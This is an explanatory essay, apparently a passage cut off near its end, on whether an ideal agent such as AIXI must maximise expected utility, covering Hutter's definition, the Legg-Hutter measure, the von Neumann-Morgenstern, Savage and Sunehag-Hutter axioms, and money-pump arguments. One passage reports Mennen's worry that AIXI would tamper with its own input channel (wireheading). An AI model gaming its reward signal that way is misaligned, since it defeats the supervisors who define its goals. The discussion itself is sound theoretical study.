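# Must an ideal agent maximise expected utility? The question in AIXI and related theories

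## AIXI and its rule for choosing actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with no experience of its world, learns how that world responds, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody can run AIXI, because its definition uses quantities that no program can compute. Theorists use it as a standard of perfect learning and planning for an agent with unlimited computing power.

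AIXI chooses its actions by maximising expected utility. An agent that follows this rule assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome. For each course of action, it averages the utilities, weighting each outcome by its probability, and it takes the course with the highest average. Economists and philosophers were arguing about the rule long before AIXI. Some theorists think that rationality requires an ideal agent to follow it. Others think that the rule is only a sound working assumption, that an ideal agent may violate the axioms behind it, or that an agent that knows very little about its world should not represent its uncertainty with a single probability distribution.

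### Actions, percepts and histories

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a reward signal. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and next action.

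*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the scheme with a game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. A player who does not know whether the coins are fair has to keep count of the results and adjust the guesses accordingly.

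AIXI faces the same problem with almost none of the helpful assumptions. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a thesis on agents like AIXI, drops that assumption. The environment's response may depend on anything in the history, most of its state may be hidden, and it may contain traps, which are parts the agent cannot leave once it enters them.

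### Building the agent

The agent does not know its environment, so it begins with a list of candidates. AIXI's list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, getting ever closer without overshooting. This includes all computable environments, as well as some whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one, which complicates the definition of expected utility.

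Next, the agent needs to say how seriously it takes each candidate before it has seen anything. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. One more bit of program halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a short loop prints it, so its $K$ is small; a typical irregular string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The weights are Occam's razor with numbers attached, except that complicated candidates never drop to zero. Adding up all the candidates, each with its weight, gives the universal mixture:

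$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

Then the percepts start to arrive, and the weights move. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the step as follows, for a history $h$, an action $a$ and a percept $e$:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h,a)}{\xi(e \mid h,a)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight falls to zero and stays there.

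What remains is to turn these beliefs into an action. The agent wants reward, but a sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, so it discounts: it multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a factor $\gamma_k$, and the factors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give the example of a factor that falls by five per cent a step. A reward of 0.7 then counts for about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead, and for just over 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h$, is the expected discounted reward from that point on:

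$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen when an agent with policy $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ after history $h$. Dividing by the sum of the remaining discount factors keeps the value between 0 and 1 if every reward is in that range.

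The agent does not know which $\nu$ it is in, so it works with the value of the policy in the mixture. Leike shows that this equals the average of the policy's values in all the candidates, each at its current weight:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

AIXI is the policy for which this number is highest. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the same definition and adds that it does not pick out a single agent, because several policies may tie. Which policies qualify can also depend on the choice of reference machine, since that choice affects every $K$.

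The formula contains two averages. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ averages over chance inside one environment, such as how the coins land. The sum over $\nu$ averages over environments, because the agent does not know which one it is in. AIXI treats the two averages alike, and much of the later dispute is about whether it should.

The agent has four parts: a set of hypotheses, a prior over them, a way of updating, and a decision rule. People dispute all four, especially the prior, but whether an ideal agent must maximise expected utility is a question about the decision rule alone. (Some critics would also replace AIXI's single mixture with a set of distributions, because the rule they prefer needs one.) The problem that AIXI is meant to solve does not determine the rule. Leike describes the problem as choosing a policy that collects as much expected reward as possible in any environment of a given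 class. He says this statement is deliberately vague, and it leaves open how to balance more reward in some environments against less in others. An average with weights $2^{-K}$ is one way to do so.

### A safe action and a risky one

To see the decision rule in isolation, suppose that experience has ruled out all but two environments, A with weight 0.7 and B with weight 0.3. The agent has one choice left, between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 in either environment and a risky action that gives 1 in A and 0 in B.

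| | In A (0.7) | In B (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Risky action | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The expected utility of the risky action is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, against 0.6 for the safe one, so AIXI chooses the risky action. Because the payoffs are utilities, they already reflect the fact that the second half of a fortune is worth less than the first, so that fact gives no further reason to prefer the safe action.

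A second agent could have the same two hypotheses, weights and way of updating, and so agree with the first on every fact and probability, but choose the action whose worst possible result is best. The worst result is 0.6 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so this agent chooses the safe action.

The other parts of AIXI still affect what it does. Suppose that before choosing, the agent receives a percept that had a probability of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. The mixture had given it a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the weight of A falls to 0.28 / 0.52, or about 0.54. The expected utility of the risky action also falls below 0.6, so AIXI too chooses the safe action. Its choice switches when the weight of A crosses 0.6.

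AIXI's decision also depends on how many choices remain. Suppose environments A and B each have weight 0.5. With one choice to make, AIXI takes the safe action, because its expected reward is 0.6, against 0.5 for the risky one. With two choices in a row that count equally, it does better to try the risky action first, because the reward reveals which environment it is in. In A it collects 1 twice, and in B it gets nothing, switches to the safe action, and collects 0.6. That averages 1.3, against 1.2 for playing safe both times. AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to add more to later reward than the experiment gives up, since it has no separate drive to explore.

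### Reward and utility

Hutter defined AIXI with a reward where a decision theorist would expect a utility function. Reward is part of the percept, so it comes from outside the agent. For a robot, Leike suggests, it might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. A utility function, as AIXI theorists mostly use the term, belongs to the agent and assigns a number to each whole history. The discounted sum of rewards is one such function, so AIXI does maximise an expected utility. But a utility function over histories could also ignore the reward signal, or be defined where there is no reward signal.

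The early proposals to replace reward came partly from worry about what a reward-maximiser would do. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that AIXI, given the chance, would tamper with its own input channel so as to observe good things, when the point was to make good things happen. The usual name for this is wireheading. Another contributor, Anja, had already suggested an agent with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Mennen thought that this helped only a little, because such a utility still depends on nothing but what the agent sees and does, and any gap in the instructions against wireheading would be there to exploit. Mennen's alternative gives a utility to the pair of the program that the world runs on and the actions that the agent takes. The universal mixture is already a sum over programs,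 so the change is easy to make. For a given plan of action, the agent computes

$$\sum_q U(q, y)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

over all the programs $q$ that fit the history so far, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program and $y$ is the sequence of actions that the plan produces when $q$ runs the world. It then follows the plan with the highest total.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a version of AIXI for a wide class of utility functions. The paper credits earlier suggestions to Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau, as well as Mennen. Orseau's agents differ most from the original AIXI, because they seek knowledge and explore out of a desire for surprise.

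All of these proposals change what the agent averages, but they keep the averaging. Mennen's agent still maximises a weighted sum, with the same kind of weights as Hutter's, so someone who thinks that an ideal agent may take the safe action in the example will object to it for the same reason as to AIXI. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Wyeth and Hutter quote, combines the question of what to average with the question of whether to maximise an average. It says that goals and purposes in general amount to maximising the expected value of a summed reward signal. But an agent can maximise an expectation without using a reward signal, as Mennen's does, and it could also use the signal without maximising its expected value.

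### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

There is a well-known result that looks like a proof that AIXI chooses correctly. Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a restriction that makes discounting unnecessary. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in these environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score.

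Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is the same sum as the value of a policy in the universal mixture, apart from small differences in the set of environments and the treatment of discounting. A policy's score is therefore essentially its expected reward under the universal prior at the start of its life, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises this expected reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the connection. They derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents by intelligence, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) defines universal intelligence as an agent's expected performance, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) puts AIXI at the top "per definition". Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the measure in terms of the expected values of utility functions,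 and makes AIXI's top score conditional on the agent and the measure sharing a reference machine.

This means the top score is not independent evidence for expected utility. If the measure covers only the two environments of the example, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, it repeats the expected-utility calculation, and the risky action scores 0.7 and the safe one 0.6. If actions are scored by their worst result instead, the safe one wins by 0.6 to 0, so each rule comes first on the test that is based on it. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, however, the worst-case test cannot distinguish between agents across all computable environments. One of those environments never gives any reward, so every agent would have a worst case of zero and they would all rank equal. A critic who wants a rival measure has to narrow the set of environments or compare an agent's reward with what it could have got.

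Legg and Hutter also argue against judging agents by a single outcome. In their example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" wins the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent action is one expected to lead to success, given what the agent knows, and they want a test that rewards such actions at least on average. The example is a good argument for judging a choice by the information behind it, but a weaker one for taking the mean, because an agent that guards against the worst case is also acting on its information.

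### AIXI as a present-day ideal

AIXI is a quarter of a century old and still used to reason about advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, calls the AIXI framework the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It uses AIXI to bound superintelligence from above and current trends to bound it from below. Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, who helped build the theory, are among the report's fourteen authors, so its view of the framework is not independent. The report calls AIXI optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, which does not mean that AIXI collects the most reward in every environment.

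Genewein and colleagues list several shortcomings of AIXI. It cannot be computed, and the theory has been slow to yield practical algorithms. Because AIXI is incomputable, it is also outside its own set of hypotheses, so it cannot model itself, or other agents like it, as part of the world. A critic may also object that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong thing to care about when we live in one of them. This last objection comes close to challenging the decision rule, but the remedies they consider, a smaller set of hypotheses or a different reference machine, change the averages and keep the rule of averaging. They defend Bayesian updating and the universal prior as motivated from first principles, but take the aim of maximising expected reward as part of the problem statement. Meulemans and colleagues also keep this aim. They rebuild AIXI so that it predicts its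 own actions as well as its percepts, and it still looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

### What "necessary" could mean

Researchers who keep a rule for twenty-five years may think it is necessary, or they may have had no reason to change it. The claim that expected utility is necessary can mean at least three things.

The claim that an ideal agent must maximise expected utility can mean that rationality forbids any other rule. On this view, an agent that accepts the given probabilities and utilities but takes the safe action in the example has made a mistake, even if the outcome is good. The usual argument derives the rule from axioms about preference. An observer can't tell from one safe choice that an agent has broken the rule, since the agent might put the probability of A below 0.6, so the argument has to find the fault in a pattern of choices. To answer the argument,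 a critic needs an example of an agent that breaks the rule without any error in its reasoning.

The claim that an ideal agent must maximise expected utility can mean that no other rule performs as well. This is a mathematical claim, but it has no definite meaning until we define good performance. The Legg-Hutter measure is unsuitable for the reasons above. One could instead measure how close an agent comes to the reward of the best policy for its actual environment, or how much reward it is guaranteed across some set of environments. An agent might do as well as any other on such a test while violating the axioms, and a poor prior could make an agent do badly even if it satisfies all of them.

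The claim that an ideal agent must maximise expected utility can also mean that the theory cannot be built without expected utility. AIXI uses averaging for more than the final choice. The value of a policy in the mixture is an average of its values in the candidate environments, so the agent can use its beliefs directly in planning. The value of a policy now is an average over its values one step later, so the agent can in principle work out its best plan backwards from the end. Leike also points out that when AIXI reaches a history it had planned for, its original plan is still the best one by its updated beliefs. A theory with another decision rule has to replace each of these properties or show that it can manage without it. If nobody has found the replacements, that is a practical reason to keep using expected utility until somebody does, but it would not show that an agent that chose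 differently was irrational.

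## The view that rationality requires expected utility

The best-known argument that rationality requires expected utility comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It sets four conditions on an agent's preferences, none of which mentions utilities, and proves that any agent that meets them chooses as if it were maximising an expected utility. An agent that doesn't choose this way must break at least one of the conditions, so anyone who thinks rationality requires all four must also think it requires choosing this way.

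### The four axioms

The preferences are between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the axioms with an apple, a banana and chocolate. Suppose the agent likes chocolate best and bananas least.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered an apple or a banana, it may not mind which it gets, but it always has a view.
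- Transitivity: if the agent prefers chocolate to an apple and an apple to a banana, it prefers chocolate to a banana.
- Continuity: there is a weighted coin, paying chocolate on heads and a banana on tails, that the agent likes exactly as much as an apple for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", for any coin that can land either way.

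Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to rank them. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy, the example Bowling and colleagues use, need not think them equally good. Most of the dispute about the theorem concerns completeness and independence.

### From preferences to numbers

The proof assigns each outcome a number by comparing it with the best and worst outcomes. Chocolate, the best, gets 1, and the banana, the worst, gets 0. By continuity, the apple is exactly as good as flipping some biased coin that gives chocolate on heads and the banana on tails. If that coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the apple gets 0.6.

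Now take a lottery that pays chocolate with probability 0.2, an apple with probability 0.5 and a banana with probability 0.3. Independence allows us to replace the apple with the coin that the agent likes equally well, and the agent will like the new lottery exactly as much as the old one. Only chocolate and bananas are left, and the total chance of chocolate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. This is also the expected utility of the original lottery:

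$$u(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Every lottery reduces in the same way to a single chance of getting the best outcome. Independence implies that the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one, and transitivity then implies that it ranks the original lotteries in the same order.

The proof assumes that a coin toss inside a lottery can be treated as part of one larger lottery, with the probabilities multiplied out, so it doesn't cover agents that care how many stages a gamble has. The choice of 0 and 1 for the two extremes is arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

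The theorem also shows why it would be a mistake to take the safe action in the earlier example, a sure 0.6 instead of a 70 per cent chance of 1. If these payoffs are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, then 0.6 means that the agent is indifferent between the safe payoff and a 60 per cent chance of the best one. An agent that chooses the safe payoff over a 70 per cent chance of the best one is therefore inconsistent, because it should prefer a 70 per cent chance to a 60 per cent chance.

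But AIXI's payoffs are rewards that come from outside the agent. An agent that takes the safe action might value a reward of 0.6 at 0.8 and maximise the expectation of that value, so the theorem gives no reason to maximise expected *reward*. It does exclude an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility under any rescaling of rewards, such as one that takes the safe action whenever B has any probability above zero. That agent violates continuity, because it prefers the safe payoff to every gamble on the best payoff, however close to certain the best payoff is.

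### Deriving the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but nobody has told AIXI how often each environment occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is closer to AIXI's situation because Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Its beliefs can be inferred from its choices. For example, if it would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, it treats rain as more likely than heads. Savage's axioms ensure that all such comparisons fit one probability distribution, and that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility under it.

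AIXI considers infinitely many environments, but Savage's axioms only guarantee that probabilities add up correctly over finitely many separate events, as Sunehag and Hutter (2011) point out in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*. The economist Kenneth Arrow found an additional assumption that extends this guarantee to infinitely many events. Savage's theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should have. An agent that starts out more confident in some elaborate world than in a simple one can satisfy every axiom, so the weights $2^{-K}$ need a separate defence.

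### Axioms for an agent like AIXI

Sunehag and Hutter wanted a version of the argument for reinforcement learning. They take the rewards as given and derive the probabilities. Their agent faces contracts, each of which pays a positive or negative reward depending on which event occurs, and it counts as rational if it meets these conditions:

- It has a verdict on every contract: accept, reject, or either.
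- It is willing to accept a contract exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse contract, in which gains and losses change places.
- If it accepts two contracts, it accepts their sum, and it accepts any positive multiple of a contract that it accepts.
- It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and never accepts one that loses whatever happens.

Sunehag and Hutter prove from these conditions that exactly one probability distribution fits the agent's verdicts. Under this distribution, the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. The proof is geometric. With two events, each contract is a point on a plane, and the acceptable contracts fill one side of a straight line through the origin, whose slope gives the probabilities.

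Suppose the agent is just willing to accept a contract that gains 0.3 in environment A and loses 0.7 in environment B, which fits a probability of 0.7 for A. Choosing the safe action over the risky one amounts to accepting another contract, which loses 0.4 in A and gains 0.6 in B. Together, the two contracts lose 0.1 in either environment. These conditions forbid accepting contracts that add up to a guaranteed loss, so an agent that would take the first contract has to choose the risky action.

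Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this result does imply that the agent maximises expected reward, because of the condition on sums and multiples. Under that condition, an agent that accepts a small gamble must also accept the same gamble with stakes a million times larger, which few people would do with money. The condition is plausible only if the rewards are already utilities, so it assumes something about the payoffs that a cautious agent would dispute.

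The requirement that the agent judge every contract also matters. Sunehag and Hutter observe that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities. Someone who wants a pizza on time, and thinks the two local companies are equal in price and quality, only has to judge which is more punctual. An agent needs numerical probabilities when it must be ready for any reward structure, as a universal agent must.

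To extend the result to a sequence of actions, they treat the agent as choosing a whole policy at the start, for a finite number of steps. For each later step, they hold the history so far fixed and consider only contracts on what remains. Bayes' rule follows, and at each step the agent maximises its expected total reward given that history. But they *define* the later agent's preferences as the earlier agent's preferences restricted in this way. The result therefore describes an agent that stays consistent over time, but does not show why it would be irrational to be inconsistent.

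The problem of adding up probabilities returns when the list of environments is infinite. An agent could satisfy all the earlier conditions and still give every environment probability zero, if it judged policies by their average performance far along the list. Sunehag and Hutter exclude this agent by also requiring that an agent's verdict on an infinite contract match its verdict on every sufficiently long initial part of that contract. Every remaining agent, including AIXI, gives each environment a weight, and the weights have a finite sum.

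The same is true of an agent with quite different weights. What the agent averages can also vary. Sunehag and Hutter show that the sum can be rewritten so that the agent maximises the expected *fraction* of the reward attainable in each environment, with the weights adjusted to compensate. The two versions make the same choice at first, but their choices can differ once the agent updates its weights on new percepts.

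### When a goal can be a reward

Sunehag and Hutter assume that the agent's goal already has the form of a reward. To make Sutton's reward hypothesis precise, Bowling and colleagues ask what an agent's preferences must be like for a reward to express its goal. Their agent has preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. They place no restriction on how the environment works and compare two policies by the histories that each would eventually produce.

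If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is a utility $u$ for histories, and the reward for a step can simply be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history. However, this reward can depend on everything that came before, so calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. To get a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which is the same for every pair of histories. For example, if one history is worth 10, another is worth 4, and the factor for some step is 0.5, putting that step in front of both reduces the difference from 6 to 3.

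They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1.

The added axiom is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. An agent might aim to take different actions in two successive states, in either order. Whether its second action is good then depends on its first. Bowling and colleagues show that no discount can make this goal satisfy the axiom, yet the goal does not seem irrational. They also find that a common type of engineering goal, to maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit, can violate independence and continuity. Their theorem establishes which goals a reward can express, not that an agent should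 give up any other goal. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed axioms for planning over time, and likewise mostly declined to argue for the classical axioms on which they build.

These results do not automatically apply to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter remark that results of this type usually rest on Markov assumptions that do not hold in their setting. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows arbitrarily complicated environments, but makes a Markov assumption in its axiom about $\gamma$. The original AIXI satisfies that axiom if its discount falls by the same percentage at every step, because its reward arrives as part of the latest percept. A version of AIXI with an arbitrary utility function over histories generally does not. The four classical axioms do not need the Markov assumption, but they do not transfer automatically either. Bowling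 and colleagues apply them to ordinary probability distributions over finite histories, whereas AIXI's histories have no fixed end and its probabilities can add up to less than one.

### Choosing as if

Each of these theorems starts from an agent's preferences and proves that there are numbers that fit them. None shows that the agent contains these numbers or calculates with them. The proof above assigns the apple 0.6 because the agent is indifferent between the apple and a particular coin, so the 0.6 can't be the agent's reason for being indifferent.

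In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a hospital administrator called Robert who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices are equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life. Robert may never have put a price on a life, and may think it wrong to do so. Sunehag and Hutter similarly allow probabilities to be implicit in the behaviour of a person, a dog, a computer or a set of rules.

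AIXI works in the opposite direction. Hutter specified a prior and a reward, and defined the action as the result of a calculation. An agent that satisfies the axioms has to choose as *some* maximiser of expected utility would, but it could make those choices by habit, a table of responses or any other method. So the theorems cannot show that an ideal agent must have AIXI's internal design, even if we accept every axiom.

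The usual arguments for the axioms also require an agent that has preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that they apply only to an agent whose own choices might prevent it from getting what it wants.

### The money pump

The usual argument for accepting the axioms is that an agent that violates them will accept a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. It has a slice of mushroom pizza and 100 pennies, and will pay a penny to swap its slice for one it prefers. It pays a penny to get pineapple, another to get onion, and a third to get back to mushroom, which leaves it with 97 pennies. After 33 rounds it has the same slice and one penny left.

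The pizza example comes from Yudkowsky, though in his version the agent pays for only one swap per round, which is enough to keep it losing money. The agent loses by its own standards, since it would rather have the slice and 100 pennies than the slice and one. The argument doesn't settle which preference the agent should give up, because any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would stop the pump. The loss also doesn't require a swindler. Yudkowsky repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

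The money pump argument assumes that the agent judges each swap separately. An agent that foresaw the whole series of swaps might refuse the first one and keep its money, even though its preferences would still be circular.

Yudkowsky gives a similar money pump for preferences that violate independence. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play at all. In the pump, a switch starts on the $1 million option. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back. Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch alone. Critics of independence have answers to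 this, and critics of completeness deny that a similar pump works against incomplete preferences.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that demonstrations like these are not proofs, and cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. Roughly, the theorem says that any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some prior or does worse than a rule that does. This result is weaker in the present dispute than it may appear, because Wald scores a rule in each possible state of the world by its average loss there, and so assumes averaging over chance within a state. The theorem also allows any prior. In the earlier example, neither action beats the other in both environments, so the theorem rules out neither. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the broader claim that such theorems count against every agent that does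 not maximise expected utility.

### Capable agents and avoidable losses

Omohundro used the argument about losses to predict how self-improving machines will behave. In a talk that his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), put online, he said that it hardly matters whether an AI begins as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. If it can improve itself, he said, it will try to remove its irrationalities and vulnerabilities, and every such system will converge on the rational agent of economics. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) traces that design to von Neumann's work. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) adds that these systems will want to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

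While that last prediction concerns how an AI works internally, Yudkowsky draws a more cautious conclusion, mostly about how it will look to us. He accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But if an AI is much more capable than we are, we will not be able to spot its remaining mistakes, so we may as well think of it as having coherent preferences.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, puts the argument into a form that is easier to test and applies it to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to ours. The argument assumes that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades with a guaranteed loss, and that artificial general intelligence will not be open to such trades. It follows that artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximised expected utility.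 This conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do, and Bales doubts that it does, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility.

Bales finds a gap in the argument for continuity, since nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate it. The nearest thing is an agent that refuses to run any risk of some terrible outcome, however small, for the sake of a better result. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a million or one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so there is no guaranteed loss, though the choice may look foolish. Bales thinks a capable system might well behave like this. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering would accept a fixed loss for any reduction in its probability. He suggests either dropping continuity, since there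 are formal models that do without it, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption, and neither option makes it a requirement of rationality.

### Would anyone run the pump?

An agent may be vulnerable to a money pump that nobody ever uses, and Bales points out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody offers. Someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do it. If the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs a supply of the mineral. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still fall for false information, give in to threats or lose money to a better-informed investor, so an adversary who can't money-pump it can try one of these instead.

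Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into, say, making it better at finance. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is intractable, and so is behaving exactly as if one had calculated them. An AI with inconsistent preferences may itself have reason not to fix them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI prefers.

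Bales offers suggestive evidence from institutions. A company board that decides by majority vote can end up with circular preferences even if none of its members has them. Many companies let their boards vote despite strong competitive pressure, so either such boards are rarely money-pumped or voting is worth the risk. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, identifies much the same hidden assumption. An expected utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that is not yet one has no reason to agree.

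Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still expects competition and training to push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This forecast seems about right. It is much weaker than Omohundro's claim that all self-improving systems converge on the same design.

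These objections are weaker when applied to an *ideal* agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, so calculating expected utility takes no resources from its other tasks. The likelihood of meeting an exploiter also matters less, because an agent that would accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards has conflicting preferences whether or not anyone offers the trades. But the case for the continuity axiom has the same gap for an ideal agent as for a real one.

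Cole Wyeth holds that a Bayesian superintelligence must optimise some utility function using a rich prior, and so must resemble AIXI at least in structure. He expects better theories to generalise AIXI, much as mathematicians generalised the Riemann integral. The claim is plausible, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the superintelligence is Bayesian. An agent that has a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses by expected utility already shares AIXI's main parts, and a prior rich enough for an unfamiliar world makes the resemblance closer. Savage's axioms were supposed to settle whether a superintelligence has to be Bayesian in this sense, but Wyeth does not treat the question as closed. His paper with Hutter also considers interpreting AIXI's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, and an agent with such beliefs needs a decision rule that can handle more than one distribution.

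## The view that expected utility is a sound working assumption

A theorist can build on expected utility without claiming that rationality demands it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want), takes this approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Her programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and starts from AIXI. She lists five key problems with AIXI and agents like it, then briefly discusses AIXI's reliance on expected utility, which she does not count as a key problem.

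Three of the five large problems are familiar criticisms of AIXI: it needs unlimited computing power, it is not guaranteed to do well in any particular world, and its utility depends only on what it observes. The fourth is that AIXI gives itself a privileged place in the universe, because it judges a hypothesis by how briefly a program can describe the agent's own percepts. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, but equations for the colours falling on one person's retina would be very complicated. The fifth is that AIXI is an ideal agent with a given goal, while Kosoy also wants a theory for working out which real systems are agents and what their goals are.

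### Theorems as evidence

Kosoy treats the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage as important evidence for expected utility. She argues that because a few natural assumptions lead to a fairly narrow mathematical object, we should be more confident that the object is a useful model. In her view, critics who attack the axioms one at a time miss the point, because they are looking for a hole in a proof that nobody should have expected. She asks what a watertight proof would look like even if expected utility is the philosophically correct rule.

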